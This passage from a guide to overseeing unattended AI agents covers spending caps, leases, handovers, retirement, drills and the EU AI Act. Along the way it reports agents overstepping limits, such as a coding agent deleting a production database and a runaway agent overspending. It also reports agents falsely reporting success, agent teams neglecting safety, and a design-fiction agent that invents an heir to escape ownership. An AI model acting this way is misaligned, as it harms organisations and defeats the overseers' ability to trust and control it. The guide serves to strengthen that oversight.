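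An organisation can use both warnings and automatic limits. *SPOQ* (2026), a paper on teams of coding agents, describes a runaway agent that used about $15 of tokens before anyone detected it. The paper recommends issuing a warning at 80% of the budget, slowing the agent at 90% and stopping it at 100%. During an operator's absence, the warning helps only if it reaches the deputy, but the slowdown and the stop still work.

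### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital had warnings, monitoring software and senior staff on duty, but it lacked a limit where one was needed. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the day's events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to track when it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight began installing new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician did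 not install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders to the market after it had bought or sold all the shares the customers wanted. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

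From about 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building in an account for unmatched trades. Their monitoring software showed trades only after they happened, fell behind when trading was heavy, and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This switched on Power Peg on those servers too.

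The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. At an even pace, these would have passed $2 million in about a second, too fast for a person to respond to an alert. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies.

The SEC faulted Knight for having no firm-wide threshold that would block orders before they went out. It also noted that no control compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The SEC said Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

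Both controls would suit an unattended agent. The clinics could compare the number of orders their suppliers receive with the number of items running low. They should also delete tools and schedules the agent no longer uses, since these can start running again by accident.

### Five kinds of limit

| Limit | Who enforces it | What it stops | What it misses | Cost in interrupted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
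| Spending cap | A purchasing service, model provider or cloud company | Further spending | Harm that costs little, and bills from elsewhere | Essential purchases stop too |
| Short-lived credential | The service that accepts it | New actions by the agent or a thief | Damage before it expires, and machines already running | A job may end halfway |
| Maximum lifetime | The scheduler or platform | An agent everyone has forgotten | Early faults, and anything the agent leaves behind | Somebody must set up useful agents again |
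| Ceilings on sub-agents and requests | The platform or model provider | A sudden burst of activity | A slow, steady fault | Large jobs take longer or fail |
| Reversible actions only | The system the agent would change | Deletions, payments and publication | Mistakes nobody notices in time | Drafts pile up until a person approves them |

None of these limits should depend on the agent's cooperation. An instruction such as "spend no more than $5,000 a day" is useful, but an agent can misread it or lose track of the total.

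### Why a late bill cannot serve as a cap

Enforcing a spending cap requires knowing how much the agent has spent, but cloud bills often show this hours late. AWS updates the figures in its Budgets service up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs can pass a threshold before the customer is notified. AWS says the billing data behind those figures may arrive only once a day.

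At the DN42 agent's rate of about $272 an hour, an agent could spend nearly $3,300 in a 12-hour gap between updates to the spending figures. Lowering the budget from $500 to $100 would hardly reduce that. Customers can set an AWS budget to trigger an automatic action, such as blocking new machines, but the action relies on the same delayed figures.

Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* gives developers code that cuts off a project's billing when costs exceed its budget. Google warns that delays can still let spending go over. The cut-off also stops every service in the project, and a person has to turn billing back on. The Python version starts in a simulation mode, which is sensible for testing but would be easy to leave on by mistake. Until a developer turns that mode off, exceeding the budget only produces a log entry reading "Billing disabled. (Simulated)", and the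 charges continue.

An organisation can restrict what its agents can buy rather than wait for the bill. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant, advises blocking expensive types of machine in the accounts that agents use, InfoQ reports. With that block in place, AWS would have immediately refused the DN42 agent's request for five large servers. The block would not limit the number of machines, so an agent stuck in a loop could still rent many small ones.

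### Caps that act before the money is spent

A true cap blocks an action beforehand if it would cost more than the money left. AWS's *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025) describes a cap that rejects a quantum computing task before creating it if the task would exceed the remaining budget.

This is harder with a language model, because nobody knows beforehand how long its reply will be. The program making the request has to set aside enough for a long reply and release what it doesn't use. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested this method with a cap low enough for ordinary runs to exceed it. All 30 runs without the advance check went over the cap, and none of the 30 with it did. When there was only one agent, a four-line counter worked as well as Khan's more elaborate program.

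A simple spending counter can fail when several agents share a budget. Suppose $10 is left and two agents check the balance at the same moment, each wanting to spend $8. Both see enough money, and together they spend $16. In Khan's test of this fault, all 30 runs exceeded the budget. When the program let only one agent use the balance at a time, none did.

Khan's default method sets aside roughly four to six times what a request ends up costing, so it might refuse a $1 request when $3 is left. A more exact estimate avoids most of this but adds a second or two to each request. The method is also unreliable for models whose hidden reasoning is billed, because the usual limit on reply length does not cover that reasoning. Many agents now use such models, so they also need a cap from the model provider.

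Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets between 2023 and 2026. They come from public bug reports, so they show that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, show how to calculate the most attempts a job can make before it starts. Each step has a maximum number of attempts, m, and the whole job can send finished work back for repair at most R times. The total is then at most

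(R + 1) × (the sum of m over all steps)

A job with three steps, four attempts per step and two repairs can make at most 36 attempts, 12 in the first pass and 12 more after each repair. If each attempt can cost at most $0.50, the job can cost at most $18. This limit holds only if the whole job shares a single repair allowance. If each step had its own, two steps could keep sending work back to each other forever.

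Their system also reserves part of the budget so that a job that hits its limit still leaves a written handoff, which an operator returning from leave would need. But documented limits can go unenforced. When Bhardwaj and colleagues checked their own work, they found six such limits.

Caps run by outside companies are harder for an agent to bypass, but their behaviour during a long absence varies.

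| Cap | What happens at the limit | What it can miss | What happens if nobody returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic monthly spend limit | Anthropic refuses further requests to its models | Purchases the agent makes elsewhere | Access resumes the next month |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Google pauses one service in one project | Running machines, storage and other services | Google lifts the cap the next month |
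| AWS project spend limit | AWS stops everything in the project | Spending outside the project | AWS deletes the project's data after 90 days |

Because the caps reset each calendar month, an orphaned agent could use up to four monthly allowances if its operator is absent for 90 days from mid-January to mid-April. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says that enforcement is not instant and that customers pay for any overrun. The caps cover four services, including Google's AI models but not ordinary rented servers, and IT Brief UK describes them as being in public preview.

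The AWS limit, so far available to only some customers, has the opposite drawback. It keeps a project stopped until its owner raises the limit, but if nobody acts within 90 days, the organisation loses the project's data. That data may include the records it needs to find out what went wrong, so the clinics should keep copies of the agent's log somewhere else.

According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, an organisation can also set limits for separate workspaces. Without a workspace limit, a runaway agent could use up the whole organisation's allowance and stop every other agent. Each important agent should therefore have its own workspace, especially because a limit on the default workspace may not count sessions of Anthropic's managed agents.

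### Who should renew a credential

A short-lived credential expires after a set time, such as an hour, but a program can renew it automatically, which arguably makes it permanent. Keeping an hourly credential active for 90 days would take 2,160 renewals, and a program could make all of them after the operator had left.

A short-lived credential that the agent can renew itself gives no protection when the operator is absent. It still helps against theft, because a stolen copy soon stops working unless the thief can renew it too.

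The lease described earlier solves this, because the program can renew the credential only for a set time after the operator or deputy last checked in. The agent, its sub-agents and any program using the operator's login should not be able to extend that time. A renewal should also leave the agent's spending cap and permissions unchanged, so that a deputy in a hurry cannot expand the agent's powers while renewing them.

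Even when a person has to renew an agent, they can start doing it out of habit. A deputy might renew the clinics' agent every few days for a year because it seems to be working. The clinics could allow the deputy two renewals in a row, after which the managing director would have to appoint a new operator or let the agent stop.

Anthropic's enterprise plan has a similar separation for spending, in which members request a higher limit and administrators decide whether to grant it. A program with an administrator's key can also process these requests, so the agent must never have that key.

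### Lifetimes, sub-agents and request rates

A maximum lifetime is stricter than a lease because nobody can extend it. When it runs out, somebody has to set the agent up again, which is a good time to ask whether anyone still needs it. The lifetime should be longer than any planned absence. The seven-day expiry on Anthropic's lighter repeating jobs, for example, would end a job halfway through a two-week holiday.

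A time limit on each task is also useful. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes how, in mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village spent four days searching for a contact list that one of them had invented, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A two-hour limit would have ended the search without anyone having to convince the agents.

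Some agents start sub-agents to handle parts of a job. If a person stops only the main agent, its sub-agents may keep running unnoticed. Reid and colleagues, whose framework Australia's industry department commissioned and published in August 2026, recommend three controls. Recursive shutdown means stopping an agent also stops every agent it started. A time-bounded lifespan makes a sub-agent end by itself if the shutdown message never arrives, as might happen if the main agent crashes. Population and resource caps limit how many sub-agents can run at once and how much they can use.

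OpenAI's *Subagents* describes such caps in Codex, the company's coding agent. By default, Codex keeps at most six agents open at once and does not let sub-agents start their own. In batch jobs, each worker has 30 minutes. If a user allowed three levels and each agent started six more, one request could create 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 sub-agents. The limit of six at once would slow them down, but the user could still pay for all 258.

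Codex sub-agents inherit the main agent's permissions, including any setting that turns off approvals. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing permissions each time one agent delegates to another, which is safer when nobody is watching. If a sub-agent in an unattended run needs a new approval, the action fails and Codex reports the error to the main agent. The run therefore doesn't wait forever for approval, but the job may remain unfinished.

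Rate limits can stop a burst of requests, but the standard ones are far too high to protect a small deployment. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 4,000 requests a minute to its newest models, while the clinics' agent might need a few hundred a day. Anthropic's input limit also doesn't count text stored from earlier requests, so a loop that keeps rereading the same material may not trigger it. The clinics should set a much lower limit of their own.

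Khan's experiments show that a spending cap can work in short test sessions, but they did not cover agents left unattended for months. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, lifespans and population caps, but they present no experimental results for these measures and note that data on real failures are scarce. Nobody seems to have compared agents with and without these controls during a long absence. The controls are still worth having because they take little effort to add and it is easy to see how they would work.

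### Harm that costs nothing

Some of the most harmful actions an agent can take cost almost nothing, so a spending cap won't prevent them. Reid and colleagues mention a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live production database. A credential without permission to delete would have prevented the deletion.

The clinics' agent could also cause trouble without spending anything, for example by cancelling every outstanding order and leaving the shelves empty. The clinics could limit it to two cancellations a day, which the suppliers' systems or the purchasing service should enforce. It could then cancel at most 10 of about 40 orders over the five days before a hold.

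Counting works less well for private information, because one email could contain every patient's record. The agent does not need those records to order gloves, so the clinics should give it no access to them. For other actions, they can set a daily limit equal to the most harm they would accept before a person checks on the agent, divided by the number of days that might take.

### What the clinics could lose

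The clinics can now calculate the most their agent could waste before it goes on hold. They keep the $5,000 daily cap for the first four days. When the deputy's call goes out at 96 hours, the purchasing service automatically cuts the cap to $1,000, and the hold begins a day later.

(4 × $5,000) + (1 × $1,000) = $21,000

| Arrangement | Most the agent can spend |
|---|---|
| Four days at $5,000, one at $1,000, then a hold | $21,000 |
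| Five days at $5,000, then a hold | $25,000 |
| 90 days at $5,000 with no hold | $450,000 |

The hold makes by far the biggest difference. The lower cap saves only $4,000 here, but it would save more if the clinics moved weekend holds to Monday. The agent would then keep ordering for 151 hours if the operator fell ill after answering on a Tuesday, and it could spend up to $35,000 at the full cap or $23,000 at the reduced one.

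These figures apply if the cap covers any 24-hour period. If it resets at midnight instead, an absence from Friday at 17:00 to Wednesday at 17:00 spans six calendar days. The agent could spend $5,000 on each of the first five and $1,000 on the sixth, for a total of $26,000. The figures also exclude the cost of the model and any rented computers, which need their own caps.

The lower cap also makes the stock run out roughly 18 hours sooner, on Monday night instead of Tuesday afternoon, because the agent can place only about two orders of average size on the fifth day instead of eight. The emergency phone order planned for Friday would then arrive too late, so the clinics should move it to Thursday at noon and have the agent spend its last $1,000 on whatever will run out first.

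## Handing an agent over or shutting it down

Spending caps and holds give the clinics a few days, during which somebody has to take the agent over or retire it. Both are much easier while the departing operator is still there to help. When an engineer leaves without a handover, their agents often stop working or keep running on the engineer's keys (Dodds, 2026, *When an engineer quits, their AI workflows break*).

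### A planned departure

Suppose the clinics' operator resigns with four weeks' notice and the deputy agrees to take over. The departing operator should first update the agent's inventory entry.

| What to record | The clinics' entry | Why a successor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, operator and deputy | The managing director, the new operator and a new deputy | Staff know whom to call |
| Purpose | Keep 6 days of supplies on the shelves | The successor can judge whether the agent is doing its job, and whether anyone still needs it |
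| Location and controls | The hosting account, the schedule and the way to stop it | Nobody has to search for these during an emergency |
| Permissions | Supplier logins, the purchasing service and a mailbox | Some may stop working when the operator leaves |
| Standing commitments | Orders on their way and a monthly contract for syringes | Stopping the agent does not cancel them |
| Known faults | It orders twice when one supplier's website is slow | The old operator corrected this by habit |

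Known faults are probably the easiest thing to leave out of handover notes, because an operator who fixes the same mistake every week may no longer think of it as a fault. It helps if the deputy writes the entry on faults while watching the operator work.

The two should then run the agent together for two weeks. In the first week the operator does the work and the deputy watches, and in the second they swap. The agent places about 112 orders in that time. If a common fault affects 1 order in 50, and the errors are independent, the deputy has a 90% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.98^112). For a fault that affects 1 order in 500, the chance is only 20%. The operator therefore has to describe the rare faults, and preferably demonstrate them. The same goes for anything that happens once a year, such as renewing a supplier's contract.

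The formal transfer should come at the end of this period, because the previous owner can't demonstrate much after losing access. According to Microsoft, when an administrator gives a Microsoft 365 agent a new owner, the previous owner immediately loses all access, including the right to read it. For agents made in Copilot Studio, one of Microsoft's building tools, the change does not affect other co-owners, so the deputy could start as a co-owner. Microsoft notes that the new owner also needs a Copilot Studio licence and membership of the environment where the agent is kept, so it is better to check both in the first week.

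Before the operator leaves, the deputy should sign in with their own account on their own device, stop the agent, check that orders have stopped reaching suppliers, and start it again.

### Why a name in a register is not yet a successor

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own logins, shows how a register can be complete while nobody is in charge. A sponsor is answerable for the agent's purpose and decides whether to keep it. A technical administrator, whom Microsoft calls an owner, manages its settings and credentials. According to Microsoft, an agent must have a sponsor when it is created, but it doesn't need an owner.

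When an agent's sponsor leaves the organisation, the system automatically makes the sponsor's manager the new sponsor, according to Microsoft's guide for administrators, so the agent still has a sponsor on record. But Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that the manager is not told unless administrators set up notifications. Without them, the agent keeps all its permissions and "no human actively knows they are now responsible".

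Even the automatic transfer may have to be set up by an administrator. Another Microsoft page lists it as a task that administrators can add to the workflow for people who leave. The software company Simform concludes that the transfer happens only through this task, and only if the leaver's record names a manager. An organisation can check whether the transfer happens by creating a test account with a test agent and then marking the account as a leaver.

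A manager who does get the message may still lack the permissions to do the job. According to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which records a September change to Microsoft's documentation, sponsors can disable an agent, but only a technical owner or an administrator can turn it back on. This division is usually sensible. But if the clinics' new sponsor disabled the ordering agent on a Friday evening and it had no technical owner, the stock would run down until an administrator returned.

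Open-source projects have the same trouble with access. Zimmermann cites a study of about 1,900 popular projects, in which fewer than half of those that lost their key developers survived. The surviving projects usually did so because a contributor took over, and these contributors said getting access to the project was a significant barrier. Zimmermann adds that a person may have enough access to maintain a package but not to appoint the next maintainer, which only postpones the problem.

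An inventory should list the successor's name, the date they accepted the job, and the date they last signed in and stopped the agent. If either date is blank, the agent does not yet have a successor.

### One person or several

A single named person can resign, fall ill or die. A group lasts longer, and Microsoft allows a group to be an agent's sponsor. Zimmermann makes a similar case for packages that belong to organisations. Belonging to an organisation does not guarantee that anyone will maintain a package, but someone should still have access to it. However, each member of a group may leave a problem to the others, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

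In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in teams of AI agents. In one task, agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but the data provided made it impossible to do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of eight coding agents and a project manager, all running on the same model.

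With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. A model that read the transcripts found that the Mythos Preview teams tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to try to fix harm they noticed. Across all five models, the single agent's average advantage was 24 points, which fell to 4 once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours.

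Srinivasan and colleagues then found that telling every agent it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having the agents review each other's work. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points and made it more reliable across models.

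In a second task, recommending news articles, naming a lead helped inconsistently, although the lead and the document together usually brought the team's results close to the single agent's. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap than in the first task. All the models came from one company, and each task forced a choice between safety and a business goal, so a team without that conflict might behave differently.

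The study bears directly on organisations that use a team of agents, including a team that watches other agents. They should name a lead and give it the power to act, because a lead that can only report problems is a different arrangement that has not been tested. The study is not evidence about human teams, because the agents were copies of one model following written instructions and had no holidays, careers or other jobs.

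For people, the case for naming one person is more practical. If the clinics' agent starts ordering the wrong drug at 9 p.m., staff should already know whom to call to stop it. That person may not answer, so there is also a case for having several. The clinics can do both by giving three people working access and making one of them responsible each week. The person going off duty should get a reply from the next one before handing over.

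### Finding and freezing an orphaned agent

After someone leaves unexpectedly, the organisation has to trace their agents through the records those agents left. It can list the agents on each platform, add any that appear only in login records, key lists or bills, and compare the names attached to them with the current staff list. It should then ask each named person to confirm that the agent is theirs. A completed owner field is not enough to show that a person is still responsible, since Microsoft lets a program be an agent's technical owner, and a group can remain in the register after everyone in it has left.

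Microsoft 365's administration site has a dashboard that lists ownerless agents, and according to Microsoft, only people in two senior administrator roles can assign them new owners. The site shows unpublished drafts from Copilot Studio but not from Microsoft's other building tools. Administrators can also run a rule that transfers ownerless agents in bulk to the previous owners' managers, though Microsoft supports this only for agents made with its simplest tool, Agent Builder. Administrators can review the list first, and they should consult the managers at that point, because a manager who suddenly receives 20 unfamiliar agents is unlikely to examine them all.

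Microsoft's other controls vary in how much they stop.

| Control | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assign a new owner | Gives a person the agent's files and the right to edit or delete it | Covers shared agents from Agent Builder and Copilot Studio only |
| Block an agent | Prevents everyone in the organisation from using it | For agents made in SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry, affects only Copilot Chat |
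| Delete an agent | Permanently removes the agent and its files | Covers Agent Builder agents only |
| Disable an agent's identity | Refuses it new access tokens | Doesn't cancel keys issued by outside companies |
| Disable a blueprint, the template for a set of agents | Stops all of them and prevents new ones | Can break related agents in other organisations |
| Block all agent identities | Refuses tokens to every agent with its own identity | Doesn't cover an agent acting on behalf of a signed-in user |

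An administrator who blocks a Foundry agent may only remove it from a chat menu. Disabling the agent's identity is a better way to freeze it. Even then, if the clinics' agent held a key issued by a supplier, it could keep ordering until the supplier cancelled that key. Microsoft warns that the last control in the table can make useful agents fail and push staff towards less transparent kinds of login.

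An administrator on duty and the agent's sponsor should each be able to freeze the agent without first finding its owner. If the agent is doing visible harm, they should freeze it immediately. Otherwise, they should first spend an hour or so reading its recent activity, because a freeze can also do harm. Whoever freezes the agent should then write to everyone it has recently dealt with to say what has stopped and ask who needs it.

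There is no standard period to wait for a claimant. The software archives mentioned earlier allowed anything from 90 days to a year. For an agent, a reasonable period is the longest likely gap between its runs, plus enough time for someone to notice that a run has failed. If nobody knows its schedule, the organisation should assume it runs once a year.

A Microsoft policy now in preview comes close to this rule. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to the company's documentation, the policy notifies an agent's owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables its identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. If a yearly job fails 365 days after the agent last ran, someone has 90 days to complain before the deletion. The policy works less well for quarterly jobs. Three of the four gaps between the first days of successive quarters are longer than 90 days, so the policy could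 disable an agent a day or two before it was due to run.

The policy also misses an orphaned agent that still runs every night. Microsoft is previewing another kind of policy, which requires people to reconfirm an agent periodically. This should catch the orphaned agent, provided people don't reconfirm it out of habit.

Anyone who claims an agent should be able to explain what it does, show that they need it and take over as its operator. The event-stream takeover is a good reason not to give an agent to the first person who offers to help. If nobody suitable appears by the deadline, the organisation should retire the agent.

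### Retiring an agent in order

The order of the steps matters because some of them remove what others need.

1. **Tell the people and programs that depend on it.** They need time to arrange a replacement, and on npm an announcement led projects to drop abandoned packages sooner. The clinics should give suppliers and staff a final date and the name of someone to contact.
2. **Stop new work.** Turn off the schedule and every other trigger, including requests from other programs. Otherwise the agent will keep adding commitments while somebody tries to close them.
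3. **Settle what is still open.** Wait for orders to arrive, return what nobody wants, and cancel contracts and subscriptions. This has to come before the credentials go, because a person may need the agent's accounts to do it.
4. **Revoke the credentials.** Cancel each one with the service that issued it, then check that the old key fails.
5. **Preserve the logs.** Make the final copy after revoking the credentials, so that it includes the agent's last actions and any later attempts to use its keys. Make it before deleting the agent, because deletion may destroy the files. The clinics will need these records if a supplier disputes an invoice.
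6. **Keep names and domains registered until nothing calls them.** A stranger who registers an old name could receive the agent's messages. Log the requests that still arrive, tell whoever is sending them, and wait at least a year after the last one in case something calls annually.

Organisations can easily leave the fourth step half done. Rencore's *Policies for Microsoft Agent 365* calls an agent "half-decommissioned" when an administrator has disabled its user account but its identity remains active. The agent's mailbox and its presence in Teams chat disappear, so it looks retired to colleagues, but it can still obtain tokens and act.

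If an intruder may have control of the agent, the organisation should instead revoke the credentials first and then settle the open commitments by hand, even though this will take longer. It should also copy the logs straight away, in case the intruder tries to delete them.

### When the owner dies

If a sole trader dies, the executor can usually retire an ordinary agent by following the same steps, provided they know it exists and can get into its accounts. The hosting company and the bank can help, because the agent depends on an account and a payment card in the dead person's name.

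An agent that holds its own money may not need its operator to keep it running. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) considers agents that run on a blockchain, a shared record kept by thousands of independent computers. Such an agent can earn cryptocurrency by trading, keep it in its own wallet and use it to pay for computing. Special hardware can hide the wallet's keys even from the person who set the agent up. If the money runs out, the agent freezes, but anyone can restart it by sending more, perhaps decades later. A project called Spore.fun has run agents with their own wallets since 2024.

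Hu and Fangting wrote the protocol as design fiction, in the form of a draft technical standard dated 20 February 2035. No blockchain enforces it. The standard requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry reports the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir does not claim it, verified humans vote on a new owner. If too few vote, the agent passes to a common pool.

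Hu and Fangting then test their own design by attacking it, using language models to help play both attacker and defender. A thief could bribe the people who certify deaths and take over a living person's agents. Someone profiting from a dead person's agent could hide the death. If a valuable agent passes automatically to an heir when its owner dies, the heir has a motive to murder the owner. Hu and Fangting respond by requiring several independent certifiers, delaying the transfer and letting the supposedly dead owner object. In the last attack, the agent hires people to pass identity checks on its behalf, invents a human heir and so becomes its own owner.

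This is a thought experiment, so it can't show how likely any of these attacks are. The claim that nobody could shut such an agent down is also too strong because, as the paper acknowledges, companies that issue some digital currencies could freeze the agent's money, and other services could refuse to deal with it. But the thought experiment does expose a real problem with automatic handovers, which rely on proof that the owner has died and that the heir is a real person. An attacker can fake either proof. Hu and Fangting also leave open what happens when an heir refuses the agent, which seems quite likely if it comes with debts or a backlog of complaints.

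A sole trader can avoid most of this by keeping the agent's money in an account an executor can reach. The trader should leave the inventory entry and instructions for stopping the agent with a solicitor or accountant. A phone call from a relative should be enough to pause the agent, because if the relative is mistaken, the trader can restart the agent and will have lost a few days' work. Transferring the agent or its money should require a death certificate and a waiting period, during which the solicitor tries to reach the trader by phone.

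## Testing an absence plan and judging it adequate

The clinics' written plan now includes a timer, a deputy, a hold, spending limits and notes for a successor. Any of these could be broken without anyone being able to tell from the document, so a proper test requires somebody to be absent. The dead-man pedal on the Waterfall train passed its inspection every 90 days because a conscious person pressed it, but the inspection never covered what an unconscious driver's leg would do.

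### An unannounced drill

Emergency planners often begin with a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through what they would do. O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)* says Google's engineers play a version called Wheel of Misfortune, sometimes by re-creating a past incident. The clinics could talk through the DN42 case in an hour, with one person playing an agent that keeps renting servers. They would learn whether people know the plan, but not whether the deputy would answer a real call.

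18F, a former US government technology team, wrote instructions for a more practical drill for responding to a leaked key. Staff first make sure everyone knows whom to inform. They then publish a fake key, practise replacing it and remove it from the code's history. Because the key is fake, a mistake during the drill does no harm.

The clinics can rehearse an absence similarly. The operator and the finance manager choose a week when the shelves are full. The managing director has agreed to a drill some time this year but doesn't know the date, and the deputy knows nothing about it. The operator checks in for the last time on Friday at 17:00, then does other work, ignores the reminder text and stays away from the agent and its accounts. The finance manager watches the purchasing records and ends the drill if stock falls below three days' supply or the agent starts doing damage.

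The operator has to stay completely silent during the drill, because the drill can reveal that the system is mistaking something else for a sign of the operator's presence. If the deputy's phone has not rung by the 97th hour, either the call has failed or something other than the operator has restarted the timer, as the automatic horn did at Hoxie.

The finance manager takes five measurements, using records that the agent cannot change.

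| Measurement | How to take it |
|---|---|
| Time until somebody detects the absence | From the operator's last check-in until the deputy hears about it, not until the system sends a message |
| Time until the deputy acts | From the call until the deputy renews the lease, stops the agent or places an order; promising to look into it does not count |
| Actions taken meanwhile | Orders and dollars in the purchasing service's log, compared with the supplies that were running low |
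| Whether the hold took effect | Orders that reach suppliers after the hold should have begun |
| Time to restore service | From the start of the hold until somebody has counted the stock and placed a correct order |

Shapira and colleagues found agents that falsely reported success, so the finance manager should not rely on the agent's own report to check the hold. The manager should also send a small test order with the agent's credential and see whether the purchasing service rejects it.

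If the deputy responds promptly, the hold never begins, so the clinics need a second drill in which the deputy secretly stays silent too. They can test the software in an afternoon on a copy of the agent, with a fake supplier and the 96-hour and 120-hour timers shortened to minutes, but this doesn't test the people.

A single pass is weak evidence of reliability. A deputy who misses one call in ten will pass a single drill 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that the deputy answers at least nine calls in ten, the clinics would need 29 successes in a row, which is too many when each drill takes most of a week. Drills are better for finding faults than for measuring how often they occur. Each drill is also a false alarm for the deputy, so one surprise call a year is probably enough.

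### Planting errors to see whether anyone is looking

A drill reveals little about an operator who checks in on time but has stopped reading the agent's work. Airports have a similar problem with baggage screeners, who may go years without seeing a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag.

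*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked at a European airport. The system added a fictional item to the images of 2.9% of bags. Screeners knew about the system but not which bags it would choose. When a screener suspected a prohibited item and pressed a button, the system immediately revealed whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examined the image again without it; otherwise, staff searched the bag. The system recorded every hit and miss, and European Union rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

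The airport's records covered 728 screeners and about 1.2 million fictional items over four years. Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on these items with their results in about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. This is good evidence that fictional items measure a real ability, although it comes from only one airport.

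However, screeners caught a larger share of fictional items than of real ones, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would stop 90% of smugglers. It also took about 100 items per screener before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners rather than chance. By the last six months, the number needed had risen to 189 because most screeners were scoring so well that their scores hardly differed. They may have improved or come to recognise the stored images.

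Some images also look fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 screeners examine 600 such images. About one in six looked artificial, for instance because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Poorly aligned items were easier to spot but had little effect on the overall score. The researchers estimate that without them the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

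Planted items can also make people more attentive. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the displays contained one. When the researchers mixed 50 extra displays that they knew contained a T into the 250 ordinary ones, the students found more of the ordinary Ts without raising more false alarms. In a second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os. The more often the planted letter was a T, the more real Ts they found, but planting one letter did little to help them find the other.

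That result suggests that if the clinics plant only wrong quantities in the agent's work, the operator may get better at checking quantities but still miss a supplier's changed bank details. The planted errors should include every kind of mistake the clinics most fear. Letters on a screen are much simpler than purchase orders, so it is uncertain how much of the benefit would carry over.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in agents' output, and suggest that an operator who misses one could be given a break, different duties or retraining. The study in which 1,053 testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands used much the same method. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the test without supervising any better. The clinics should tell the operator that they plant errors, and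 should keep the results out of pay reviews.

The clinics handle 8 orders a day, so altering 2.9% of them, as the airport did with bags, would take more than 14 months to produce 100 results. The clinics don't need that many, because they aren't ranking one operator against 700 others. Planting one error a week for ten weeks is enough to reveal serious inattention. An operator who normally catches 90% of errors would catch six or fewer of the ten only about 1% of the time, while one who normally catches half would score that low 83% of the time. Seven out of ten is therefore a reasonable pass mark.

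A planted order must never reach a supplier, so the purchasing service has to block it whether or not the operator notices it. The order must also stay out of the agent's memory. Otherwise the agent might stop ordering gloves because its memory shows 500 boxes on the way.

### What European law requires

The two articles of the EU's AI Act most relevant to an absence plan apply only to high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, or because its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk. The clinics' ordering agent probably would not, but an agent that decided which emergency patients to treat first would.

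Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and override or reverse its output. They also need a stop button or similar control that halts it in a safe state. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

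Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that use is creating a serious risk. It must also keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for an orphaned agent, because the records of how it went wrong may be gone by the time somebody finds it.

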